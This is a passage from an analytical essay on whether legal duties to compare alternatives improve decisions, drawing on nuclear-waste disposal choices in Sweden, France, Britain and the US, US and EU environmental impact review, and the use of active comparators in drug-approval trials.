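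This stability is weak evidence that KBS-3 was the better method. KBS-3 would have won every time if it was better and SKB had compared the two methods fairly, but also if SKB had started with a preference for it and never learned enough about boreholes to doubt it. Finland's choice of KBS-3 somewhat supports the first explanation, but the Finnish programme developed alongside the Swedish one, and two people from it sat on the 1992 panel. The two regulators' assessments are stronger evidence, since neither regulator had a design of its own to promote. Even the one sympathetic to boreholes never claimed that they were better, only that it was too early to rule them out.

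The written evidence about boreholes improved. Sweden got a clearer description of the method, an estimate of what it would cost to develop and a proper account of the zero alternative. In its earlier review, the Inspectorate had criticised SKB's conclusions less than its presentation, which it found hard to follow, and it considered the new version much better. But the duty to compare alternatives did not produce any measurements from a test borehole. As the earlier example of methods A and B suggested, a written comparison is of little use if nobody learns anything new about the less familiar method.

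The dates here do not show the long delays that critics of comparison would expect. The government made its demand in January 2000 and its decision 21 months later, in November 2001. Comparison accounts for less than the full 21 months, because the authorities were also reviewing SKB's choice of sites during that time. Four years passed between the court's opinion and the government's approval, but the open questions then were about the canister and the consent of the host municipality. If the government had ordered the full borehole programme and waited for the result, the delay would have been closer to SKB's figure of 30 years.

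The duty to compare methods probably had its greatest effect on legitimacy, though nobody can measure how large that effect was. Swedish municipalities can normally veto a repository, and two of them, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, asked for the hearing on boreholes. Jacob Spangenberg, a leading politician in Östhammar, said that his municipality was not competent to judge which method was best. Its council had to rely on experts, but it could at least watch them answer critics' questions in public before it voted. But the groups that objected in 2001 were still objecting in 2025. A comparison written by the applicant seems to reassure undecided people more than those who distrust the applicant.

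Scrutiny of KBS-3 itself had the most effect. The court weighed SKB's safety analysis against everything SKB's opponents had submitted, and found that the analysis did not address serious doubts. Swahn had told the 2007 hearing that new information began to appear only after the environmental groups received more funding. A government looking for flaws in a proposed method may therefore get more for its money by paying critics to examine it than by requiring the applicant to write about alternatives. In Sweden, even this scrutiny changed only the evidence and the timing of the decision, not the design.

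### Comparing before there is an applicant

France dealt with the gap in knowledge by paying for research first. A law of December 1991 gave researchers fifteen years to study transmutation of the long-lived waste, burial deep underground and long-term storage near the surface. The atomic energy commission studied transmutation and storage, the waste agency Andra studied burial, and an independent commission reported on all three every year. Parliament committed itself to return to the question in 2006.

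France chose deep burial and required the repository to be reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can change course. It kept transmutation only as a subject of research, partly because the technique could not deal with waste that France had already set in glass. France therefore chose the same strategy as Sweden, but the options it rejected had received substantial funding. The law required a comparison of broad strategies, not of Andra's mine design with deep boreholes. Andra did not apply for permission to build until 2023.

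In Britain, a plan for an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site collapsed in 1997. In 2003 ministers appointed a Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which would not build anything itself, to start again. The committee began with a long list of options that included firing the waste into space and burying it under the seabed. It removed those that failed basic tests, then scored the rest with specialists while asking the public which criteria mattered and how much. In 2006 it recommended deep burial, with secure storage until a repository was ready.

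The committee also advised the government to leave room for other methods, such as borehole disposal. This advice was easier to give without a thirty-year investment in a competing design. But an independent committee can compare only methods that are already known, and this one did not have the time or money to develop a new one. Despite wide consultation on the choice of strategy, Britain was still looking for a place to put the waste almost twenty years later.

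The United States went furthest in restricting comparison. Its Department of Energy had compared several disposal methods in 1980, including very deep holes, and chosen mined repositories. In 1987 Congress told the department to stop studying two other candidate sites and concentrate on Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law also excused the department from considering, in its environmental impact statement, whether the country needed a repository, whether there were alternatives to burial and whether another site would be better. The department did compare Yucca Mountain with not building the repository, but it did not have to address the questions that Nevada most wanted to argue about.

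If comparison were the main cause of delay, the American programme should have been the fastest of the four. The department did not apply for a licence until 2008, a new administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped the funding. Nevada fought the project throughout, and its main grievance was that Congress had chosen the site by ruling out the other candidates. It would probably have fought even after a fair comparison, since few states want the waste. Sweden spent years arguing about a method it never adopted, yet it has a repository under construction, while the United States has no active plan for one.

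## Whether comparison improves decisions enough to justify the delay: environmental impact assessment

Congress suspended part of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) when it excused the Yucca Mountain programme from comparing its main alternatives. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, so it has been applied far more often than any rule on nuclear waste. It is much harder to find out what the comparison of alternatives itself achieves.

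### How an American review works

Most federal actions covered by the National Environmental Policy Act never get a detailed comparison of alternatives. Agencies exempt whole categories of routine work and write a short assessment when they are unsure how serious the effects will be. They write a full environmental impact statement only when they expect significant effects. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) examined 33,976 of that agency's decisions between 2005 and 2018 and found that 1.9% had a full statement.

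An impact statement opens with the project's purpose and need, meaning what the agency wants to achieve and why. This short passage determines which alternatives qualify. A bridge, a tunnel and a ferry all qualify if the purpose is to get people across a river, but only a bridge qualifies if the purpose is to carry road traffic over the river at Mill Street.

The agency then picks a "reasonable range" of alternatives that would serve the purpose. It studies some in detail and briefly explains why it dropped the rest. It also has to describe the no-action option, the American name for the zero alternative. Since 2023 the U.S. Code has required agencies to include in that description any environmental harm that would come from not acting. This strengthens the case for a wind farm, for example, if refusing it would keep a coal plant running.

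After the public has commented on a draft, the agency publishes a final statement and then its decision. It may choose any of the options, including the most harmful, because Congress set rules for the report but left the choice to the laws that govern each agency. A railway regulator, for example, has to consider transport and trade as well as wetlands, and NEPA doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

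### Six options with the same growth built in

The Mendenhall Glacier, 12 miles from downtown Juneau, is the most visited summer attraction in Alaska. Most visitors come on cruise ships and reach the glacier with tour companies, which need permits from the US Forest Service. In December 2023 the agency approved a new welcome centre, more parking, longer trails and a much higher limit on visitors. Katharine Miller, who lives nearby, sued without a lawyer and won in part. Judge Sharon Gleason of the US District Court for the District of Alaska set out the history in *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025).

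The Forest Service had studied six versions of the project as well as the no-action option, but all six assumed that visits would grow by 2% a year, because the agency had defined the project's purpose as accommodating "projected future visitor use". One version planned for 15 years of growth, two for 20 years and three for 30. They would have raised the limit at the main visitor area from about 545,000 visits a season to 752,000, 830,000 or 999,000, an increase of at least 38%.

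Nobody had studied improving the facilities while keeping or lowering the limit. The no-action option kept the old limit, but also the old buildings and car parks. A resident who wanted shorter queues without more tour buses had no option to support. The agency correctly said that restricting numbers would not meet the project's purpose, but it had itself defined that purpose in a way that ruled out restrictions.

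It also argued that 2% growth was an estimate and not a policy, but Gleason disagreed. The number of tourists who will arrive in Juneau may be a forecast, but the Forest Service chooses whether nearly all of them should be able to visit the glacier when it issues permits. All six versions reserved 87% of the capacity at the main visitor area for commercial tours. Gleason found that the purpose was unreasonably narrow and had made the higher limit "preordained".

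The Forest Service compared its statement of purpose to one an appeals court had upheld, in which the Federal Aviation Administration defined the purpose of a new airport terminal partly as meeting passenger demand. Gleason answered that Congress had declared artificial limits on airport capacity to be against the public interest, whereas the Forest Service had instructions only to manage the glacier for recreation, largely in its natural condition. An agency needs some purpose, or its list of alternatives would never end. Gleason's test was whether Congress or the agency had made that purpose narrow.

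Miller's victory changed little in practice. In May 2026 Gleason refused to cancel the plan. KTOO's *Federal court decides not to scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* (2026) reports that she saw a "serious possibility" that the agency would reach the same decision again, since the site is already overcrowded. The Forest Service must clarify the purpose and consider a range of growth projections. Until it does, it must keep its promise not to issue more commercial permits, according to Juneau Empire's *Federal court allows Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center project to proceed after lawsuit* (2026). Its first progress report is due by November. Meanwhile, the $25 million of building work can go ahead, and it will be harder to argue for fewer visitors after a welcome centre designed for a million has been built.

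### What American courts now expect

Few challengers get as far as Miller did. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to require that alternatives meet the proposal's purpose and need, so the Act itself now makes the purpose statement important. Congress also normally limited impact statements to 150 pages and two years, and told agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under agency procedures. This moves the American system closer to the Swedish one, in which the applicant writes the comparison.

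The White House council also withdrew the government-wide rules in 2025, and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. Under those old rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies were to use the process to find reasonable alternatives that would "avoid or minimize adverse effects". The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then moved most of that department's procedures into an internal handbook, partly so that the department could change them faster. How an agency compares alternatives now depends much more on the agency and the administration.

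The most important change in the courts came in May 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was mainly about the effects of oil drilling and refining elsewhere, but the majority also wrote that deciding which alternatives are feasible involves prediction and technical judgement, and that a court should be at its "most deferential" on such matters.

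They added that a project need not lose its approval over a flawed impact statement unless there is reason to think that the agency might reject the project after further study. This makes some sense because, as the earlier example of methods A and B showed, a study that cannot change the choice has no value. But under this rule, the agencies most determined to build are the least likely to lose an approval over a poor comparison, because they are the least likely to change their minds.

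In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner reviewed that year's appeals court decisions. Nine involved complaints about alternatives, and the courts upheld the agency's choice in eight. In one case, a pipeline regulator had refused to consider energy sources other than gas because they would not serve the purpose of transporting gas. In another, the Forest Service had put safety first in defining its purpose, and the judges accepted this even though it may have narrowed the range of alternatives.

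The exception was Willow, an oil project in northern Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management had eliminated some options because they would not develop the whole oil field, then approved one that would not either. Mondaq's *Failure to explain selection of project alternative violated NEPA and APA* notes that the judges faulted the agency for not explaining its choice but left the approval in place.

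*Seven County* probably explains little of the agencies' record on alternatives. Three of the nine decisions came before it, and the agencies won all three. The change looks bigger across all kinds of NEPA claim. By Danko and colleagues' lists, agencies won outright in 11 of 19 appeals before *Seven County* and 11 of 12 after it. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

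The law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) covers dozens of decisions, including some from trial courts, and puts the agencies' success rate at over 80%. Agencies were already winning about 80% of cases between 2013 and 2022, according to *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), a count of 387 appeals court cases by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits. The two samples are not alike, opponents choose which cases to bring, and a win means only that a judge found the agency's work reasonable, so neither figure shows how many of the comparisons were good.

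Courts also defer to regulators on the no-action option, where the choice of baseline can matter as much as the statement of purpose. In one case, a pipeline was to supply a new gas turbine at a power station, and the regulator assumed that the power company would build the turbine with or without the pipeline. Suppose that the turbine would emit 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the pipeline 0.1 million. Approving the pipeline would add 0.1 million tonnes a year if the turbine would be built anyway, but 2.1 million, or 21 times as much, if it wouldn't. According to O’Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, the judges said that this part of the analysis could perhaps have been clearer, but deferred to the regulator.

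Challengers still win sometimes. In February 2026 a trial judge in Washington ruled for environmental groups that had challenged an oil project in Wyoming, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026). The groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had not justified dropping options for slower drilling and lower greenhouse gas emissions.

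### Two European duties

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment gives the developer a duty much like the American agency's, but the duty covers only the reasonable alternatives that the developer has studied. In *Holohan* (2018), a dispute over a ring road at Kilkenny in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that the developer must give information on the environmental effects of every main alternative it studied, even one that it rejected early on. This applies whether the developer, the authorities or an objector first suggested the alternative. The rejected options do not need as full an assessment as the chosen project.

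*Holohan* arose under an older version of the directive, which required an "outline of the main alternatives". Since a 2014 amendment, the directive has required a description of the reasonable alternatives. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to study a greener option and reject it without disclosing it. However, a developer has nothing to disclose about an option it never studied, so a developer that expects an unwelcome result has a reason not to study the option. An American agency that ignores a reasonable alternative at least risks losing in court.

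Under the Habitats Directive of 1992, by contrast, the result of the comparison is binding, as it is on the stricter of the two routes in EU chemicals law. If an authority cannot rule out that a project will damage the integrity of a protected nature site, it must normally refuse permission. It can make an exception only if there are no alternative solutions, the project has to go ahead for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the state compensates for the damage.

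Portugal broke this rule by routing its motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve through an area protected for its birds at Castro Verde. In 2006 the Court of Justice found that Portugal had not shown there was no alternative. The authorities had examined several routes through the protected area, but apparently none that passed outside it to the west. The Forest Service's six versions of growth had the same fault. The motorway was already open by the time of the ruling, so the stronger duty did not change its route.

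The United States has a few binding rules of this kind too. Since 1966, the law has barred federal officials from approving a highway through a public park if there is a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Supreme Court enforced this rule strictly in a 1971 case about a planned interstate through Overton Park in Memphis, and that stretch was never built. In a 2026 case about a road through the Izembek wildlife refuge in Alaska, a judge rejected the NEPA claims but relied on other statutes to cancel the land exchange the road depended on, as the law firm Holland & Hart explains. Opponents who want to stop a project, and not just improve its environmental review, do better with a substantive law if one applies.

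### Whether projects change

Critics of impact statements say that agencies decide first and write the comparison afterwards. The White House council's own study, *The National Environmental Policy Act: A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997), found that agencies sometimes consulted other bodies and the public only after they had, in effect, made up their minds.

Judging by the Forest Service's files, something similar happened at the glacier. In 2019, three years before it published a draft comparing the options, the agency raised the limits on commercial visits by 10% to 12% and noted that the planned building project might allow it to increase commercial use "substantially" later.

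Yet the comparison did change the project. After comments on the first draft, the agency published a second with additional alternatives. The final plan combined parts of several, according to Juneau Empire's *Mendenhall Glacier Recreation Area improvement plan gets a final decision* (2023). It moved the welcome centre from the glacier viewing area to an overflow car park. The Forest Service also rejected a visitor centre near the face of the glacier and barred motorboats from the lake. So residents had some say over the location of the buildings and the use of the lake, but the comparison never covered the growth in visitor numbers. Comparison had a similar effect on Swedish nuclear waste disposal, where it influenced variants of the chosen method but not the choice of method.

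Larger studies also find changes. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) compared oil and gas projects in the Mountain West as companies first proposed them with the versions the government approved, and found that the expected environmental damage generally fell. *EIA Screening in Denmark* (Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv, 2005) found that developers often altered their plans during screening, the preliminary step at which the authorities decide whether a project needs a full assessment. Some of the effect therefore comes before anyone writes an impact statement, which is the usual reply to the criticism that the statement merely justifies a decision already made.

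It is hard to know how far to trust before-and-after comparisons like the one for oil and gas, because they can overstate or understate the requirement's effect. Suppose a company wants 80 wells but applies for 100 because it expects the agency to bargain. When it settles for 80, the documents show a cut of a fifth, although the company has given up nothing. Now suppose another company wants 100 wells but expects trouble over the comparison, so it redesigns the project and applies for 80. The agency approves all 80, and the reduction of 20 wells that the requirement caused does not show up in the documents.

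Counting how often agencies end up choosing the option they first preferred would have the same problem. A rate of 95% might mean that agencies ignore their own comparisons, or that they drop their worst ideas before writing anything down. None of these studies gives such a rate for the federal government as a whole. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014) that most agencies did not routinely track even what their reviews cost.

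The studies also do not separate the effect of comparing alternatives from the effects of the rest of the review process. A developer may move a road because the alternatives analysis found a better route, or because a survey found a rare orchid, a neighbour complained or a different law protected a stream. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to study similar projects reviewed with and without a duty to compare alternatives. The changes are real, and environmental review as a whole probably caused many of them, but how many resulted from the alternatives analysis is unknown.

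### How long reviews take

Reviews are long for big projects and short for most others. The White House council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)* (2020) covers 1,276 full statements. They took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 from the notice announcing the study to the final decision, and a quarter took more than six years. For a similar period, Fleischman and colleagues found a median of 131 days across Forest Service reviews of all kinds, including the exempt categories.

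Those figures cover the whole process, including time spent counting birds, redesigning the project and waiting for money. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) analysed more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and often traced delays to small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws. None of this research isolates the time agencies spend comparing alternatives.

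A single case can at least put an upper limit on the delay from adding alternatives. The whole review at the glacier took about four years. The agency added the extra alternatives between the draft of March 2022 and the final statement of May 2023, so adding them took at most 14 months, and during that time the agency was also answering comments and finishing the rest of the document.

The Utah railway case shows that the total delay attributed to NEPA can overstate the delay caused by comparing alternatives. The regulator approved the line in December 2021, less than two years after receiving the application, and produced a 3,600-page review in that time. Construction had still not started in May 2025 because an appeals court had cancelled the approval. Those three and a half years count as delay under NEPA, but the court dispute was about drilling and refining, not alternatives. The U.S.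 Supreme Court listed "more exploration of alternatives" among the things that had slowed American construction, but did not measure its effect.

We can still calculate how much comparisons would have to improve projects to justify the delay. Suppose a comparison delays a project by six months, and the project would bring net benefits of $20 million a year. If nobody can make up the lost time, the delay costs $10 million. If one comparison in ten leads to a better project, the improvement has to be worth more than $100 million on average to cover the cost of all ten delays. That is five years of the project's benefits, and a small change such as moving a car park is unlikely to be worth that much.

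The improvement needed to justify the delay is much smaller if the agency compares the alternatives while doing other unavoidable work, such as surveying birds through a breeding season. The comparison might then add only a month, and the improvement would need to be worth about $17 million. It could be worth far more than that where the damage would be permanent, as with a motorway through a bird reserve.

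The two-year deadline may shorten reviews, but an agency short of time can also meet it by studying fewer alternatives or by defining its purpose so that fewer qualify. Starting the comparison earlier would save time without excluding alternatives. An earlier start at the glacier would have meant asking residents how many visitors they wanted before drawing up six plans to accommodate more.

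## Whether rival methods can be tested before approval: medicines

If comparing alternatives before approval is practical anywhere, it should be practical for medicines. Drug companies can assign patients at random to a new treatment or its rival, then count how many in each group fall ill or die. By contrast, nobody in Sweden drilled a test borehole for nuclear waste, and a highway agency can't build the same road twice to see which route does less damage.

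To win FDA approval, a drug's benefits only have to outweigh its risks, and a company can usually show this with trials against a placebo, a dummy treatment. *Generating comparative evidence on new drugs and devices before approval* (Naci, Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, 2020) cites a national American survey in which almost three-quarters of clinicians mistakenly believed that a drug needs to be at least comparable to approved alternatives to win approval.

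### When regulators do look at rivals

The main exception is when a placebo would be unethical. European regulators apply it where an existing drug saves lives or prevents irreversible harm, according to *Evidence of comparative efficacy should have a formal role* (Sorenson, Naci and colleagues, 2011). The company must then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. The FDA makes similar exceptions, and Gottlieb's examples include antibiotics and drugs that prevent rejection of a transplanted organ.

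The EU also makes a comparison when a company wants "orphan" status for a drug, which is mainly for serious diseases that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people. If a satisfactory treatment already exists, the new drug must offer patients a "significant benefit" over it. Orphan status brings ten years of protection from similar competitors. A drug that fails the test loses that protection, but the company can still sell it if the benefits outweigh the risks.

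Under a "need clause" dating from a 1928 law, Norway could refuse to approve a safe and effective drug because it already had enough good drugs for the same purpose. Norwegian pharmacies stocked far fewer products than those in most of western Europe. Norway gave up the clause in the mid-1990s, after joining the European Economic Area, because it had to adopt the EU's approval standards. The repeal is therefore not evidence that the clause had harmed patients. But the clause probably did little to prompt new comparisons between drugs, since few companies would design a trial for a market of four million people.

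### How often a comparison exists anyway

Companies often test a new drug against an existing treatment (an active comparator) without being told to. In *Availability of Comparative Efficacy Data at the Time of Drug Approval*, Goldberg, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2011) searched the FDA's public files on 197 drugs approved between 2000 and 2010. They found data comparing the new drug with an existing treatment for 100 of them, or 51%. The share rose to 70% of the remaining 143 drugs when they left out 37 orphan drugs and 17 drugs for conditions with no other treatment. That is still about 100 drugs, so the share rose only because fewer drugs were counted in the total.

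The first percentage is useful to a doctor who wants to know how often a new drug arrives without a comparison. The second is a better guide to how often companies make a comparison when one is possible, although some orphan drugs have rivals too. The share also varies widely by disease. Socha (2011), in *Comparative Efficacy Data and Drug Approval in the United States*, gives Goldberg's figures as 89% for diabetes and 35% for cancer.

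Naci and colleagues put the share at less than half in both the United States and Europe, but the study they cite for the American figure, by Goldberg and colleagues, found 51%. In Naci and colleagues' own count of European approvals from 2015 to 2018, between about a quarter and a half of new drugs each year had at least one randomised trial against an active comparator.

The share looks even lower if researchers count trials instead of drugs. Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, found that only 15 (20%) of the 75 main trials behind 49 drugs the FDA approved in 2020 used an active comparator. If ten drugs were each tested in one trial against a placebo and one against a rival drug, 100% of the drugs but only 50% of the trials would count as having an active comparator.

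These counts don't measure whether the company chose the right rival. In *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026) studied 321 drug uses approved in the EU between 2011 and 2024. To decide which comparators were appropriate, they relied on Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which names the standard treatment for each group of patients who might take a new drug. In 58% of the uses, the company had tested the drug against the appropriate comparator in at least one patient group, and in 36% it had done so in every group.

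The 58% figure excludes another 203 uses, more than half of them for orphan drugs, because the committee had not named a comparator. Including them would make the overall share 35% if none had a proper comparison and 74% if all did.

The share fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024. Over the same period, the share of uses that rested on single-arm trials, which have no control group, rose from 3% to 25%. The fall is probably real. Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues cite a study that did not rely on the German committee and found a fall in the United States too, from 44% in the late 1990s to 29% in 2015–2017. The committee usually names the comparator years after the company designed its trial, and the best treatment may have changed in the meantime. This could account for part of the fall in the German figures, but only if treatments now change faster than they used to.

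### How many patients a comparison needs

Opponents of compulsory comparisons point to the size of the trials, which a standard formula can estimate. Suppose that 20% of patients on a placebo have a heart attack within some period and that a new drug would reduce this to 10%. The company wants a 90% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. The number of patients it needs in each arm, meaning each treatment group, is approximately:

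n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heart attack rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false finding, and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 263 patients per arm.

Now suppose an existing drug already brings the rate down to 10% and the company hopes to reach 8%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, and because the formula squares that difference, the trial needs about sixteen times as many patients.

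The company could instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show only that its drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This margin replaces the difference in the formula's denominator. If both drugs have a true rate of 10% and the margin is 2.5 percentage points, the trial is smaller than the superiority trial but still far bigger than the placebo trial.

| What the trial tries to show | Assumed rates | Patients per arm | Patients in total |
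|---|---|---|---|
| Better than placebo | 20% and 10% | 263 | 526 |
| Better than the existing drug | 10% and 8% | about 4,300 | about 8,600 |
| Not worse than the existing drug by 2.5 points | 10% and 10% | about 3,030 | about 6,060 |

In 2011 Gottlieb put the cost of each patient in a main trial at more than $30,000. At that price, the placebo trial would cost about $16 million, the non-inferiority trial about $180 million and the superiority trial about $260 million. Large trials with simple procedures can cost much less per patient, but the differences in total cost would still be big.

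These sizes depend heavily on the assumptions. If the new drug's true rate were 9%, the non-inferiority trial would need only about 1,500 patients per arm, because the drug would be further from the margin. At 11% it would need almost 8,800. So a company that believes its drug is slightly better can run a smaller, less expensive trial by setting out to show only that the drug is not much worse.

Drugs are hardest to compare when the outcome is rare. If the rates were 1% and 0.8% instead of 10% and 8%, the new drug would still prevent a fifth of heart attacks, but the trial would need about 47,000 patients per arm. Companies often avoid this problem by measuring a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of deaths or heart attacks. Surrogates change sooner and in more patients, which makes a comparison affordable, but the comparison may rank the drugs in the wrong order if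 the surrogate poorly predicts what happens to patients.

### Weak rivals and generous margins

A company whose drug has to beat a rival treatment has an interest in choosing a weak one. Naci and colleagues mention trials that compared the new drug with an ineffective treatment, or with a good drug at too low a dose. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026) includes subtler cases. One manufacturer tested a combination of two melanoma drugs, encorafenib and binimetinib, against a single older drug, but the German committee thought that previously untreated patients should have received one of two older combinations.

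Others could reasonably disagree with the committee, but guidelines for doctors may not make up for a poor choice of comparator. For American cancer drugs, the panels writing a leading set of guidelines gave their top rating to 46% of uses tested against an appropriate comparator and 40% of those tested against an inappropriate one, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave it to only 3% of uses tested in single-arm trials, which have no comparator. The panels clearly noticed when a comparator was missing, but they may have paid less attention to whether it was a good one.

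Sometimes no single comparator is right, because the same drug works better in some places than in others. *Comparative and Relative Effectiveness* (Towse, 2014) describes an international trial of new blood thinners against warfarin, an old one whose dose doctors must monitor carefully. Patients on warfarin did much better in countries that managed it well, so a new drug can be a clear improvement on warfarin in one country and a small one in another, even though the trial gives a single average result.

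In a non-inferiority trial, the company can also gain from a wide margin. In the earlier example, the existing drug prevented heart attacks in 10 of every 100 patients. A margin of 2.5 points allows a new drug to lose a quarter of that benefit. Doubling the margin to 5 points cuts the trial from about 3,030 patients per arm to about 760, but a drug that has lost nearly half the benefit could then pass.

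A new drug can pass even when its trial results are worse than the old drug's. If 10.9% of patients on the new drug had heart attacks in the larger trial, against 10% on the old one, the plausible range for the difference would extend to about 2.4 points. That is just inside the margin, so the company could claim non-inferiority.

Careless work can also help a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial. If patients forget their pills or doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, the two groups will tend to have similar results, which would count against the new drug in a trial meant to show superiority. Regulators can insist on a narrower margin and check how well the company ran the trial, but they need good earlier trials of the old drug against a placebo to know how much benefit patients could lose.

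Some trials include a rival drug without comparing the new one with it. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency* reports on the comparative evidence behind 26 approvals of drugs for mental disorders and addictions, leaving aside one for which the regulator had decided that no comparison was needed. In 21 of the 26, the company presented no evidence that its drug was better than an active comparator. In nine of those 21, the company had included an active comparator, but only to confirm that the trial could detect a working drug. This use is legitimate, but counting trials with active comparators could therefore overstate the comparative evidence.

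### Should regulators require the comparison?

Sorenson and colleagues want European regulators to require evidence that a new medicine is non-inferior to an existing one whenever another medicine exists for the same condition. They do not ask for evidence of superiority, because patients respond differently and doctors need several options. They would also consider approving a drug for a limited group of patients based on short trials, then extending the approval once better evidence is available.

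Opponents mainly object to the number of patients that comparative trials would need. Gottlieb cites a calculation in which a trial would need 49,000 patients to show that a drug with an 81% cure rate is better than one with 80%. This is a strong objection to requiring superiority but a much weaker one to requiring non-inferiority, for which he gives a range of 3,100 to 12,600 patients, though a placebo trial on the same assumptions would need only 600. He expects that companies would develop fewer drugs, and Sorenson and colleagues themselves warn that unrealistic standards could make companies abandon valuable ones.

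But researchers in some fields have already recruited enough patients for good comparisons and enrolled them in other kinds of trials. Naci and colleagues give the example of rheumatoid arthritis, where companies ran about 200 placebo-controlled trials of biological drugs over three decades. Doctors still had little direct evidence about which of these drugs worked best. A rule that redirected some of those trials to compare the drugs with each other would have required fewer extra patients than the sample sizes suggest, because some of the patients were already being recruited.

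Gottlieb also argues that the market already produces the comparisons that matter. When Plavix, a drug that prevents blood clots, was about to lose its patent, the makers of two rivals tested them against it in trials of 18,624 and 13,608 patients because they needed to justify charging more than the price of a generic. But this incentive is weaker where insurers pay for a new drug without asking for proof that it is better. He cites a survey of drugs approved in the EU between 1999 and 2005, in which only 15 of 153 main trials with active controls were designed to show that the new drug was better.

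Some worry that comparative trials would make it harder to tell whether a drug works at all. A company can address this fairly cheaply by running a trial with three groups, one on the new drug, one on the old drug and one on a placebo. In the example above, adding 263 patients on placebo to a non-inferiority trial of 6,060 would increase its size by about 4%. Gottlieb thinks most companies could not afford both kinds of trial, but in this example nearly all the expense comes from the comparison with the old drug. Where a placebo group would be unethical, regulators already require an active comparator.

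A company could save money by adding a small group on the old drug to an ordinary placebo trial. Fox News' *New drugs often marketed ahead of crucial data* (2015) quotes an email to Reuters Health from Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, who warned that the FDA would not want anyone to treat a small trial that finds no difference as proof that two drugs are equivalent. In the example, with 263 patients in each group and a heart attack rate of 10% in both, the true difference could still be about 5 points in either direction, which is half the old drug's benefit. Alec O'Connor, a doctor at the University of Rochester, argued in the same article that without any comparison doctors are "just guessing". A small trial, if reported honestly with its uncertainty, would at least reduce the guesswork and might show that a new drug is much worse.

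Brennan reports that senior officials at the European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, wanted companies to run comparative trials where useful. But they opposed a general rule because comparing a new drug with an active treatment is not always feasible. They also noted that drugs with the same average effect can suit different patients. A non-inferiority rule would allow such drugs to be approved, but it would need an exception for a drug like atovaquone, the pneumonia treatment that is worse on average but helps patients who cannot take the standard one.

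### Comparing drugs without a direct trial

If a new drug and an old one have each been tested against a placebo, researchers can compare them indirectly. Suppose drug A cuts the heart attack rate from 20% to 10% in one trial, and drug B cuts it from 20% to 12% in another. A appears to be 2 percentage points better, but that estimate combines the chance errors of both trials. With 263 patients in each arm of both trials, it could be wrong by almost 9 points in either direction.

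Researchers can improve on this by combining many trials in a network meta-analysis, which uses both direct and indirect comparisons. The trials still have to be similar enough to combine. If the patients in A's trial were younger than those in B's, A might look better only because of their age. Naci and colleagues report that Germany's drug-assessment institute, IQWiG, received 71 network meta-analyses between 2011 and 2016 and accepted only 11 as valid.

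They suggest that regulators plan the network before companies start their trials, so that the patients, outcomes and length of treatment are similar enough to compare. This would spread the cost of comparison across several companies, which is harder to arrange when each company designs its trial alone. It would also give the regulator some control over the comparison. But indirect estimates would remain imprecise until the network contained many patients, so this method cannot fully replace large direct trials for the first few drugs of a new kind.

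### What a late comparison revealed

Comparisons can also come after approval, when doctors have more patients to enrol and more time to follow them. The best-known example is ALLHAT, an American trial of blood pressure drugs that began in 1994 with mostly public money. More than 42,000 people took part. Some received chlorthalidone, an old, cheap diuretic that lowers blood pressure by making the body shed salt and water. The others received amlodipine, lisinopril or doxazosin, which were newer.

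The researchers stopped the doxazosin part early, in 2000, because patients taking it had about twice as much heart failure as those on the diuretic. The main results followed in 2002. According to Sorenson and colleagues, none of the newer, more expensive types of drug reduced the risk of coronary heart disease more than diuretics did. Patients on amlodipine also had more heart failure than those on the diuretic, but were somewhat less likely to develop diabetes.

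All four drugs lower blood pressure, and regulators had approved the newer ones years before on that basis. A fixed standard based on blood pressure could not have shown how the drugs differed in preventing heart failure. Critics of ALLHAT argued that the diuretic did better partly because it controlled blood pressure slightly better, and that stopping patients' earlier diuretics may have brought on some of the heart failure. These objections justify caution about the size of the differences, but the trial still found no sign of the advantage that would have justified the newer drugs' higher prices.

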